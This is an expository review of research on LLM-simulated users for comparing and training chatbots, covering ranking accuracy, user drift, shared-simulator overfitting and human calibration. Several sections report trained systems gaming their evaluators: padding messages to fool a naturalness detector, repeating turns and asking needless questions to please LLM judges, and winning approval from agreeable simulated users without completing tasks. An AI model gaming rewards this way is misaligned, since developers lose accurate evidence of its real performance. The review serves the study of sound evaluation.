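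A simulator can have a high correlation across the 27 groups even if it can't tell the systems apart. For example, if everyone gives lower ratings on harder problems, a simulator that reproduces this will rank the groups fairly well. In tutoring, adding the profile raised the correlation across groups but lowered it across systems. However, a difference of three pairs out of 36 is too small to show that profiles do harm.

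The document systems were also harder to rank. People's average ratings for seven of the nine lay between 8.45 and 8.82, while the tutoring averages ran from 5.61 to 8.41. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same document system, their ratings differed by more than a point 42% of the time. The human ranking of those seven systems is therefore largely noise, and a simulator that ranks them differently isn't necessarily wrong. People gave Phi-3 medium an average of 5.92, and the simulator also rated it much lower than the rest. This one system explains why the ordinary correlation between the average ratings was 0.93 when the rank correlation was only 0.37.

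Some of the disagreement also comes from the rater. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's across the 27 groups at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. Replacing the person with a simulated user reduced these correlations to 0.77 and 0.70, so the simulated user seems to have lowered agreement a little in tutoring and more in document writing.

The correlations obtained with profiles may be too high. Each profile came from a person's conversation with the same system whose rating the simulation had to predict. If a poor tutor confused a student, the profile may describe that student as struggling, and the simulated student will then struggle with the same tutor. Tennenholtz and colleagues describe this problem, in which labels contain information about the old system. It can't explain the good tutoring result obtained without profiles. But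 a developer with a new system has no profiles from people who have used it, and so can't expect profiles to help as much.

When Dou and colleagues later ranked 18 systems, they avoided this problem by giving every system the same tasks and profiles. GPT-5 was rated highest in tutoring at 8.89, just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 8.87 and GPT-4o at 8.84. For documents, 17 of the 18 systems had interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. The comparison with people provides no evidence that a simulator can order systems this close together.

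The ranking also makes it possible to estimate score gaps for several systems at once, using the share of students who reached the right answer. Five tutoring systems took part in both studies without a change of version or the removal of many human conversations:

| Tutoring system | Real students correct | Simulated students correct | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65% | 84% | 19 points |
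| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 76% | 12 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 76% | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 46% | −4 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 70% | 64% | −6 points |

Mistral Large 2 beat GPT-4 Turbo by 5 points with real students but lost by 20 with simulated ones. This reversal is uncertain because each percentage comes from only about 50 conversations, which gives each gap a margin of error of about 18 points. If five systems had identical true gaps, chance alone would produce nearly as much variation. The real students also chose their own problems. About 500 conversations per system, with both real and simulated students, would reduce the margin to about 6 points, which is still larger than many of the differences developers care about.

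### Testing the simulator on pairs with a known order

A developer can also test a simulator on systems whose ranking is already known. *An Exploration of Tester-based Evaluation of User Simulators* (Labhishetty and Zhai, 2021) proposed this for search engines. *Models and Evaluation of User Simulation in Information Retrieval* (Labhishetty, 2023) defines a *tester* as a set of systems with an expected ranking, such as systems A and B, where A is expected to perform better. The simulator searches for information on many topics with both systems, and its success rate is the share of topics on which A scores higher.

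Labhishetty applied six testers to four simulators, using 47 topics and 50,000 documents. Every tester included BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by how well their words match the query. In four testers, the rival system also used the searcher's earlier queries or clicks and should have done better. In the other two, the rival lacked part of the formula and should have done worse. The table shows four of the six:

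| System expected to win | Two- or three-word queries, perfect clicks | Two- or three-word queries, imperfect clicks | One-word queries, imperfect clicks | Random behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 plus earlier queries | 77% | 75% | 81% | 2% |
| BM25 plus earlier clicks | 79% | 72% | 64% | 2% |
| BM25, over a version that ignores how often a word occurs in a document | 34% | 38% | 36% | 0% |
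| BM25, over a version that ignores how rare a word is | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |

The first two testers detect the simulator that behaves at random. Its success rate is close to 0% rather than 50% because ties count as failures and its random one-word queries probably find nothing useful with either system.

The last two testers failed because even the sensible simulators didn't reliably produce the "known" order. One of the zeros comes from one-word queries. BM25 gives rare words more weight than common ones, but when a query has only one word, this weight multiplies every document's score by the same number. Removing it can't change the ranking, so the two systems tie. A known order therefore holds only for a particular kind of user. The full formula may well be better for people who type several words, but not for people who type one.

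To deal with unreliable testers, Labhishetty gives each simulator S and tester T a reliability, R(S) and R(T). If F(S, T) is the simulator's success rate on that tester, then

R(S) = Σ_T F(S, T) R(T) / Σ_T R(T)

R(T) = Σ_S F(S, T) R(S) / Σ_S R(S)

A simulator is reliable if it succeeds on reliable testers, and a tester is reliable if reliable simulators succeed on it. The calculation starts by treating every tester as fully reliable, then updates the simulators' and testers' reliability scores in turn until they stop changing. The two failed testers scored 0.36 and 0.33, the other testers scored 0.67 to 0.77, and the random simulator scored 0.01.

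This method needs no human data, which is also its main weakness. It measures agreement among simulators, so a group that shares an error could make a correct tester look unreliable. When Labhishetty tried an alternative formula with 50 random simulators in the pool, random behaviour got the highest reliability score, 0.98. The formula above avoided this only because random simulators almost never succeed on any tester. Fifty simulators that were all overly patient would be harder to discount.

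A company with a live chatbot can better test a simulator by using pairs of earlier releases that it has already compared on real customers. It would need many pairs, because a simulator that gets a quarter of such pairs wrong would still order ten out of ten correctly about 6% of the time. The pairs should also be about as close in quality, and differ in about the same ways, as the systems the company now has to choose between. A simulator that can tell a good shopping assistant from a deliberately bad one, like the pair that Meshi and colleagues built, may be no use for choosing between two good ones.

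Testing whether a simulator is realistic is a poor substitute for testing whether it ranks systems correctly. In *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish simulated search sessions from real ones, then checked whether the simulators that were harder to detect also ranked ten search systems more accurately. Over 48 runs, the correlation between the two was 0.09. On one collection of web searches, two simulators were about equally easy to detect, but one put 41 of 45 pairs of systems in the right order and the other only 24. The second clicked on results based on their position, regardless of content, so its clicks could hardly have reflected which system found better documents. On another collection, the simulator that was easiest to detect ranked the systems best.

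The 48 runs cover only four simulators on two collections, so the correlation is based on about eight separate cases. Zerhoudi also made the ten systems artificially, by mixing the correct ranking with random noise, and took the correct order from relevance judgments instead of from people using the systems. But the position-only simulator still shows that fairly realistic clicks don't guarantee a correct ranking.

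In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways. In one, they told the simulated user to favour a particular system by excusing its errors and giving it warmer feedback. This changed the systems' scores and ranks, but none of three existing sets of simulator tests, including one adapted from SimulatorArena, detected it. The combined scores from those tests were even better for simulated users instructed to accept broken work.

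Their own tests detected all ten changes, though they designed those tests after seeing what the others missed. One of the tests directly checks whether the simulator reproduces a reference ranking of systems. They compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions. SimulatorArena's simulator agreed best with the reference ranking, but a different one was the most faithful to the users' behaviour.

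### How a system can change the simulated user

In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses which system, so both systems get about the same mixture of people. Simulated users may differ between the two systems even when a developer gives them exactly the same description, because a language model has to fill in whatever the description leaves out and may do so differently for each system.

Gui and Toubia (2023) identified this problem in price experiments in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a grocery store customer and varied the price of 40 products from zero to twice the usual amount. Raising the stated price also raised the model's estimates of what the customer had paid last time and what competing products cost. These prices do rise together in ordinary shopping data, but an experiment should change only the price under study.

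The error affected the predicted purchases. In a survey of about 1,000 people, fewer wanted a product as its price rose, but the simulated customers' demand first rose with the price and then fell, even after Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. The model's predictions seem to have reflected what a high price implies about the product or the shop, as well as what the customer would have to pay.

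Lin and colleagues extend this finding to comparisons of AI systems and call the problem *user drift*. Their example has two health coaches and a simulated user whose prompt describes him only as a 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. To make the conversation coherent, the language model may play a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second. If the second coach gets better ratings, it may be the better coach, or it may have had a user who was easier to please.

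Let X stand for everything about the user that is fixed before the conversation, L for the part that the prompt states, and Y for the outcome. In a randomised trial, the average outcome for system a among people who match the description L is

E[Y(a) | L] = ∫ E[Y | a, X, L] P(X | L) dX

The first factor in the integral is how well the system does with a particular kind of person, and the second is how common that kind of person is. The second factor doesn't depend on a, so every system faces the same population. For a simulated user, the average is instead

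E[Y | a, L] = ∫ E[Y | a, X, L] P(X | a, L) dX

The mix of simulated users then depends on the system they are talking to. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data, in which people choose what to read, buy and use. Someone who talks with a technical coach in real life is more likely to be an athlete, so a model that has learned this pattern will infer from technical talk that the user is an athlete.

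Some invented numbers show what drift can do to a comparison. Suppose the coaches are equally good, and each satisfies 50% of athletes and 80% of less active men. With equal numbers of both, each coach has a true satisfaction rate of 65%. If the technical coach's simulated user is an athlete 80% of the time and the general coach's only 20% of the time, the rates become

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56% for the technical coach

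0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80 = 74% for the general coach

The simulation shows an 18-point difference between two equally good coaches. In terms of the ordering condition, drift has given them score gaps of −9 and +9 points. Running more simulated conversations would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Drift can also hide a real difference if it favours the worse system.

### Detecting drift

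A researcher can't observe the whole imagined person but can ask about parts of it. Lin and colleagues borrow the idea of a *negative control outcome* from epidemiology. The treatment can't affect this outcome, so if it differs between treatment groups, the groups must differ in something besides the treatment. A conversation about exercise can't change a real person's race. If simulated users report different races after talking with different coaches, the coaches must have been talking with different imagined populations.

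A good negative control must also be related to the hidden traits that matter. If athletes and less active men in the coach example had the same mix of citizenships, a question about citizenship would reveal no drift, however large the drift in fitness was.

Lin and colleagues measure drift as the total variation distance between the answers after one treatment and those after the other. They note that this distance tends to be above zero even without drift, because samples vary. For example, if a simulated user answers a yes-or-no question at random and there is no drift, the average distance will be about 0.10 with 30 trials per system and about 0.25 with five. Comparing a system with itself would show how much of the measured distance is noise.

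They looked for drift in two settings. In the first, the simulated users read a statement that favoured either a high or a low priority for reducing illegal immigration, then answered a survey question about how much priority the government should give it. In the second, they talked for several turns with a system that recommended a particular book or film, then said how likely they were to read or watch it. The system was instructed to describe it with either a positive or a negative bias. The prompts gave only each user's age and sex. Most models simulated 100 such users, 30 times each.

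Most models drifted in both settings. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring who would be having a given conversation. The film results fit this, since the two smallest and oldest models hardly drifted. But one of them, Gemma-3-4B, drifted more than any other model in the survey, so model size can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the negative controls are also questionable. The survey's controls included ideology and views on other government priorities, but reading an argument about immigration might change what real people say about either. A person may well be more likely to say they have heard of a book after a conversation about it. Differences in answers to these questions are weaker evidence of drift than differences in race.

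### Filling in the missing details

The obvious remedy is to describe the simulated user more fully, which Lin and colleagues do in rounds. They run the conversations with both treatments and measure the drift. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, they ask the simulated users about further traits after both treatments. For each simulated user, they pick one set of answers at random from all the trials, add it to the description, and run new conversations. In the coach example, the simulated man might then be a regular runner in his conversations with both coaches. Picking at random from both coaches' trials keeps the description from favouring the kind of user that one coach tends to produce.

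They added two traits per round, starting with general ones: region and income, then education and marital status, then religion and how often the person attended services. Next, they added 20 questions chosen for the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants, or how many books the person read in a year.

In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status to the description of a simulated user at first made drift worse for several models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3. Drift fell once the description included religion, and fell further with the questions about the topic. In the book and film conversations, drift fell for many models as detail was added but stayed nearly flat for others, mainly GPT-OSS-20B. Developers usually describe simulated users by the same general demographic traits that made drift worse in the survey.

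Part of the measured fall may occur because a fuller description makes a simulated user's answers more predictable. More predictable answers vary less by chance, so the measured distance can shrink even if the drift does not.

The estimated difference between the two treatments changed over the first few rounds and then settled. Lin and colleagues take the early changes as evidence that drift had distorted the first estimates, but they warn that an estimate can settle before all the bias is gone, because settling shows only that the latest questions made no further difference. In the coach example, if the added traits were region, income and marital status, and none of them had anything to do with fitness, the false 18-point difference would stay the same in every round. For some models in the book conversations, the estimate was still changing even though the demographic controls showed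 little drift.

The model may also fail to follow the prompt. When Lin and colleagues asked simulated users to repeat the traits they had been given after a conversation about a book, some models got many wrong. A long description also narrows the population, because each simulated user becomes one specific person. No people took part in these experiments, so nobody knows whether the final estimates were closer to the truth than the first ones.

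Gui and Toubia compared simulated answers with human ones and found that extra detail in the prompt can make the simulation less accurate. Adding demographic traits improved the simulated demand curve, but it was still wrong. When they also fixed the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a rule that few real shoppers follow so strictly. Mentioning the competitor's price had given it too much weight. When they increased the number of stated traits from 14 to 30 in another test, the prediction error fell and then rose.

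These results suggest that a comparison of two health coaches should state the simulated user's fitness level and leave out most other traits. A developer can often guess which traits matter by considering what each system's style would imply about its user.

Gui and Toubia prefer a different remedy, telling the language model about the experiment. A prompt that only states a price is ambiguous, because the model could predict either what customers do when they happen to see that price or what they would do if an experimenter set it. In their revised prompt, they explain that the price is random, give its range, and add that the customer doesn't know this. The revision reduced GPT-4o-mini's average error in the probability of a purchase from 53 to 40 percentage points, and it helped every model they tried. But they also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting what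 customers do, which could account for part of the improvement.

The remedy could be adapted to conversations by telling the model in the prompt that chance decided which coach the man got, then asking it to predict his next message. Lin and colleagues didn't test this, so it is unclear whether a model could keep accounting for the random assignment through a long conversation in which everything the coach says suggests a particular kind of client.

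## What happens when a system is trained against the simulator that tests it?

Developers who have a simulator usually also use it to improve their systems, not just to compare finished ones. They change a prompt, keep the change if the simulated success rate rises, and repeat, or they have a training algorithm do all of this. The final score then comes from the same simulated users, so part of the improvement may be *shared-simulator overfitting*, meaning gains from fitting the quirks of a simulator used both to build and to test a system.

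### Picking the best of 20 versions

A developer can overfit to a simulator without any training, by picking the version of an agent that scores highest on it. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of a support agent, all equally good with real customers, and runs enough simulated conversations to remove chance from the scores. The scores still differ because the simulator suits some versions better than others. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore looks about 9 points better than the average version, even though it is no better with real customers.

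The overstatement grows with the number of versions: it would be about 6 points for the best of five and over 12 for the best of 100. Fresh runs with the same simulator don't expose it, because the simulator suits the winning version just as well the second time and the extra 9 points come back. Fresh runs would expose it if the winner had only been lucky.

Selection can still be worth doing. Suppose the versions' true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently of their gaps. The winner then looks about 13 points better than average, and about half of that is real. In general, the real share is

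σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_b²)

where σ_q is the standard deviation of true quality and σ_b that of the gaps. The share shrinks as the versions become more alike in quality, which tends to happen late in development, once someone has fixed the obvious faults.

### How training creates score gaps

Reinforcement learning can create new gaps between simulated and real scores, whereas selecting among the 20 versions can exploit only the gaps those versions already have. The system holds many simulated conversations, a rater or a database check scores each one, and the algorithm makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring conversations more likely. The resulting change in the simulated score combines real improvement with growth in the gap. Training uses only the total score, so it reinforces both equally.

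The second part can dominate after very little training. When Gul and colleagues trained a simulated user against a fixed detector of unnatural conversations, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness score within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The model in training there was the simulator, but a system in training can exploit a fixed rater in the same way. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) lists other tricks that models learned when a small language model acted as judge: repeating earlier turns word for word, asking needless questions, and putting several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. All of the tricks worked less well on Claude-4.5-Opus, a judge that was not used in training.

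A system can exploit the simulated user's turns as well as the ratings. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that if simulated users agree with a system's mistakes, the system may learn to win approval instead of completing the task.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an experiment in which a program graded a customer-service system by checking the final state of a database, so there was no rater to please. The researchers trained the system with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer, once at a low temperature and once at a high one. (Temperature controls how much a language model's output varies.) They tested the system at many points during training, both with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GPT-4.1, which had not been used in training.

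The system trained with the low-temperature customer raised its training score faster and further. But on retail tasks with GPT-4.1 as the customer, its score peaked after 600 to 700 steps and then fell sharply. Its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high, so a developer who tested only with that model would have seen no reason to stop training. The system trained with the more varied customer had lower training scores, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other system's.

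The higher training score alone wouldn't prove overfitting, since a predictable customer may be easier to serve. The difference in results between the two test customers is better evidence, but it doesn't show how either system would do with real people.

### Earlier warnings

*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) found the same problem in much simpler simulators. The researchers fitted three simulated users to 697 conversations between real people and travel-booking systems. The simplest, called the bigram model, picked the user's next move using only the system's last move. The most sophisticated, the Pietquin model, also represented the user's goal, memory and satisfaction. The researchers then trained a booking strategy against each simulator. Each strategy earned points for obtaining and confirming four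 flight details and lost one point for every system action.

The strategy trained on the bigram model scored 129.9 with that model but only 62.9 with the Pietquin model. The best hand-written system scored 108.2. Strategies trained on the more sophisticated simulators, however, also did well with the bigram model. Even the bigram-trained strategy's apparent win over the hand-written system was doubtful, because the hand-written system was scored on conversations with real people and the trained strategy on simulated ones.

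*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey, described it as a common observation that strategies overfitted to one simulator may fail with another, or with people. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, added that a system trained on a more demanding simulator might score lower in simulation but serve real users better. They built six simulators for restaurant booking so that researchers could test their systems on a common set.

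Carroll, Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019 with Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves worked very well with those copies and much worse with people. Such an agent comes to depend on its partner acting as a copy would. Agents trained with a model that imitated recorded human play did better with people.

### One assistant, four simulated users

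The closest equivalent for conversations is *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Suh, Raj and colleagues. They trained four copies of the same assistant, Qwen2.5-3B (a small open model from Alibaba), each against a different simulator. They kept the algorithm, judges and scoring instructions the same, so only the simulator differed.

All four simulators used a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B:

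- The *basic role-player* received a prompt with a goal and instructions to behave like a user.
- The *role-player with a real opening* did the same, but its first message came from a real person.
- The *role-player with a persona* also had a real opening, plus a randomly chosen trait such as impatience.
- The *fine-tuned simulator* had a real opening and had learned to write the later messages from WildChat, the public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

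A simulated conversation lasted at most five user turns. Two language models then rated it from 0 to 10, knowing the user's goal, and the assistant's reward was the average of the two ratings. After training, Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator, and with a second fine-tuned simulator that had learned from later WildChat conversations. The table gives the ratings on a scale of 0 to 100:

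| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with real opening | Trained with persona | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
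| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Training with the basic role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that simulator but only 12 with the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned simulator left room for larger gains, since the assistant trained with it gained over 20 points with both simulators. As with the booking strategies of 2005, practice with the more realistic simulator carried over to the simpler one better than practice with the simpler one carried over to it.

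The top row also shows that the usual test, which uses the basic role-player, can reveal little about how assistants differ. On that test, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scores 88.5 and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scores 88.7. When the same two assistants are tested with the fine-tuned simulator, their scores are almost ten points apart.

### What people preferred

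Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each participant worked with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn the participant chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from there.

| Comparison | How often people chose the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
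| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points with that simulator but showed no detectable improvement with people, although the interval does not rule out a small one. Participants often found this assistant thorough but stiff and heavy on bullet points. They called the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator more personal, though some thought it wrote too much.

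Besides the simulated user, the judges were probably also a cause. The judges that rated the cross-simulator conversations had also supplied the reward during training, so every trained assistant had learned to score well with them. That may be why the assistant trained with the basic role-player still gained 12 points with an unfamiliar simulator but showed no measurable gain with people. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulated conversations covered many kinds of task and people did only writing tasks.

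The gains were smaller with new judges. Suh and colleagues had three other language models assess the assistants on 1,024 real conversations from WildBench, a collection held back from WildChat. Each assistant wrote only the last reply, and the judges checked it against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator did so 68.4% of the time. This order matches people's preferences, but both figures are higher than those from people.

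The human study also doesn't show which feature of the fine-tuned simulator helped. The fine-tuned simulator's conversations opened with a real person's message, while the basic role-player's were entirely synthetic. On WildBench, giving the role-player a real opening produced a better assistant. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator was better still, winning 60.0% of comparisons with that one. People never tried the assistants trained with a role-player that had been given a real opening or a persona.

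### Larger simulators and longer conversations

Building the role-player on a stronger language model did not produce a better assistant. When the original 14-billion-parameter model role-played users with personas, the assistant trained against it beat the untrained one on WildBench 61.3% of the time. Newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave 60.0% and 63.3%, differences small enough to be chance. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Among these, greater size helped only at 32 billion parameters, and even the smallest did better than the largest role-player.

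Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model learns the patterns in real messages more accurately.

The choice of training partner also mattered more as conversations went on. When the fine-tuned simulator was the test user, ratings fell in longer conversations, and they fell faster for an assistant trained with the real-opening role-player than for one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. When that role-player was the test user, ratings stayed roughly flat for both assistants. A role-player's follow-up messages are cooperative and well structured, so an assistant trained on them gets little practice with vague or awkward ones. If the assistant replies clumsily to an awkward message, the user's next message can also be unlike anything in the assistant's training. Real people's preference for the assistant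 trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to grow over the conversation.

### How far the result reaches

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage on WildBench was largest in creative writing, where the share of requirements met was almost 13 percentage points higher. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in mathematics and coding. Their human study covered only writing, where the choice of simulator seems to matter most, so the 57.3% figure probably overstates the difference for assistants in general.

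They trained only one assistant per simulator, so the margins of error don't include differences between training runs. A repeat with an even smaller assistant (1.5 billion parameters) produced the same ranking on WildBench, which makes it less likely that the first ranking was due to chance. Both assistants are far smaller than commercial ones, and a larger assistant might learn less from any simulator or find more ways to exploit it.

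Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator. They took real conversations, stopped them at each user message, and trained the assistant to write the next reply. On WildBench, this assistant matched the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator and beat all three trained with role-players. WildBench favours this method because it also asks for only one reply to a real conversation. Still, a developer who has both a role-player and real conversations might do better to train on the conversations.

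Even a simulator based on real conversations can become unreliable during training, as the assistant's replies become less like the ones in those conversations. Suh and colleagues propose starting each simulated conversation from the middle of a real one and continuing for only a few turns. This gives errors less time to build up, but the assistant may not learn habits that help later in a conversation, such as asking a clarifying question early. They also suggest collecting new conversations between people and the changed assistant, and retraining the simulator on them.

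### Kang's theorem on personas as judges

*LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (Kang, 2026) presents a theoretical result that could be read as justifying the replacement of people with simulated ones during development. The paper considers a *method*, meaning any procedure that submits something for evaluation and uses the score to choose the next submission, such as a program that searches for better advertising prompts. The judges are either people or *personas*, which are language models prompted with descriptions of people.

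Kang asks when replacing the people with personas is, from the method's side, just like switching to another population of judges, such as from New York to Jakarta. It is so if and only if two conditions hold:

- *Aggregate-only observation*: the method receives only the combined score, with no individual votes or judges' identities.
- *Method-blind evaluation*: the distribution of scores depends only on what the method submitted, regardless of who or what produced it.

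Write w_t for the submission in round t and o_t for the score it receives. Method-blindness requires a single distribution Q such that

P(o_t | history, w_t) = Q(o_t | w_t)

for every method. If both conditions hold, replacing people with personas changes Q_human to Q_persona and leaves the rest of the process alone.

An example in the paper shows why the votes must stay hidden. Two judges vote yes or no, and the score is 1 if they disagree. In one panel, each judge has a 10% chance of approving submission 0 and a 40% chance of approving submission 1. In another panel, the chances are 90% and 60%. The judges disagree equally often in both panels, 18% of the time for submission 0 and 48% for submission 1, so the scores alone can't distinguish the panels. If the method submits 0 first, sees one judge's vote, and then submits 1 after a yes or 0 after a no, its average second-round score is 0.21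 with the first panel and 0.45 with the second.

The theorem doesn't establish that results with personas carry over to people, because it does not require Q_persona to resemble Q_human. Kang says explicitly that the scores need not match, just as the same product may score differently in New York and Jakarta. Suppose people give two chatbots average scores of 60 and 70, while personas give them 80 and 75. Both of Kang's conditions can hold, and a method that follows the personas' scores will choose the chatbot that people like less.

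More personas don't help with this. If judges' scores have a standard deviation of σ and the true difference between two submissions is Δ, Kang's bound says that

L ≥ (4σ² / Δ²) × ln(1/δ)

independent judges are enough to keep the chance of ordering the two wrongly below δ. For a difference of 5 points, a standard deviation of 30 and a 5% chance of error, that is about 430 personas. But they establish only which submission the population of personas prefers.

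The first condition also excludes the kind of training Suh and colleagues used, because their algorithm learned from individual conversations and their separate ratings. The condition is a much better fit for a leaderboard that returns one number per submission.

### When one model plays every part

A developer can use the same language model as the system, the simulated user and the judge. Each pair of roles that shares a model hides a different kind of error.

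If the system and the simulated user share a model, they may not misunderstand each other the way a real person would misunderstand the system. Suppose that 10% of the system's questions are ambiguous and that people misread half of those, while a copy of the same model always reads them as intended. In a conversation with six questions, a person would misread at least one about 26% of the time, and the simulated user never would. Training can make this worse, as with the Overcooked agents, because it doesn't penalise phrases that only a copy understands.

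If the simulated user and the judge share a model, the judge isn't an independent check on the user. When a simulated customer accepts a refund to the wrong card, the judge may also mark the matter as settled. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) goes further in some experiments, training an assistant on the simulated user's own assessment of each reply. That assessment may contain useful detail, but if it is wrong about what satisfies users, the assistant is trained toward the wrong goal.

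If the system and the judge share a model, the judge may rate the system's output higher because its style resembles the judge's own. Kang's second condition doesn't rule this out, because style is part of what the method submits, and a judge can favour that style and still be method-blind in Kang's sense.

Published comparisons sometimes mix these arrangements. *LOGIGEN* lists Gemini-3-pro at 85.4% on τ²-Bench with another copy of Gemini-3-pro as the simulated user, and GPT-5 at 80.0% with GPT-4.1. LOGIGEN's best system scored 79.5% with DeepSeek-V3.2, the simulator it was trained with. The paper describes this system as competitive with GPT-5, but the two were tested with different simulators, and Seshadri and colleagues found that changing the simulator alone can move a score by nearly nine points. The comparison with the untrained version of the system, which scored 40.7%, is sounder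 because both versions were tested with DeepSeek-V3.2, though some of the gain could still come from overfitting to that simulator.

The study by Suh and colleagues has a milder form of the problem, since the assistants, the simulators and one of the two training judges all came from the Qwen family. This applied to every assistant equally, so it can't easily explain why training with one simulator worked better than training with another. But the shared model family may have inflated all the simulated gains.

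### Testing with other simulators

The obvious precaution is to test the system with a simulator that wasn't used to build it. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) did this in *MIMESIS*. They trained a simulator on human conversations, some of which included users' explanations of why they wrote each message. They also trained it to show 13 awkward behaviours, such as changing requirements midway or not answering a clarifying question. They then trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, and tested both with nine other simulators.

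The agent trained with the purpose-built simulator scored higher with all nine simulators, averaging 29.5 against 26.1 over eight kinds of task. It led by more than four points even with GPT-5.6, the model most closely related to GPT-5.5, which the other agent had trained with. This suggests that awkward simulated users gave it better practice in general, and that the gap isn't only due to the other agent overfitting to GPT-5.5. But all of these results are with simulated users, so they don't show that real people would notice the difference.

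The main objection to this remedy is that language models may share errors, since companies train them on similar text and for the same job of being a helpful assistant. Let c(a) be the part of system a's score gap that all simulators share, and e_j(a) the part peculiar to simulator j:

b_j(a) = c(a) + e_j(a)

A new simulator can expose e_j(a), but not c(a).

The earlier example had 20 equally good versions. If the gaps from any two simulators have a correlation of 0.5, the version that wins on the first simulator looks about 9 points better than average on that simulator and between 4 and 5 points better on a second. The remaining lead is still error, because the versions are equally good, but a developer might assume that the second simulator had removed all the overstatement and take what is left as real improvement. Choosing the winner by its average score over five simulators reduces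 the expected overstatement only from about 9 points to 7. If the gaps were independent, it would fall to about 4.

Some evidence suggests that different simulators share much of their error. Most of Zhou and colleagues' general-purpose simulators erred in the same direction. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude-Opus-5 or Gemini-3.8-Flash played the customer. All three simulators, built on models from different companies, therefore gave success rates about 20 points too high.

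The size of that error is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues measured exactly 63.6% with people for an older system, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the 20 points may come from GPT-5.5 being a better agent. Even so, the close agreement between the three simulators can't count as three independent confirmations of the score.

A few different kinds of simulator are therefore more useful than many similar ones. Suh and colleagues found no real difference between two assistants when they tested with the basic role-player, although people could tell the two apart. The fine-tuned simulators ranked them correctly. Phan and colleagues found that small models not trained to play users made the τ-bench tasks about 15 points too hard, whereas large commercial models made them too easy. A gain that appears with both kinds of simulator is less likely to come from an error they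 share.

If a trained system scores lower with a new simulator, the new simulator may be at fault. A developer should therefore test the untrained system with it too and compare the gain from training under the two simulators. If both systems score 15 points lower with the new simulator, it is probably just harder to satisfy. If only the trained system does, its earlier gain probably depended on the simulator it was trained with.

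## Can a small study with real people correct simulated results?

If every available simulator overstates how well a system performs, testing with more of them won't remove the error. A study with real people can reveal it, but one large enough to measure performance reliably on its own would make the simulation unnecessary. Developers therefore want to know how much a small human study can add to a large simulated one.

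Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to use the human data. In *validate-then-simulate*, researchers check the simulator against people once and, if the results agree, trust it in similar cases. In *statistical calibration*, they collect some human data for each new estimate and use it to correct the simulated result.

### Checking the simulator once

The main reason to check a simulator against real people just once is practical, because every later test needs no participants and takes hours instead of weeks. *DIAL* (2025) also provides some evidence for this approach. It reports a correlation of 0.83 between how often problems came up in simulated and real conversations, across 14 chatbot configurations built on Qwen, Llama and GPT models. A company with similar results might reasonably trust its simulator to test a fifteenth configuration of the same sort.

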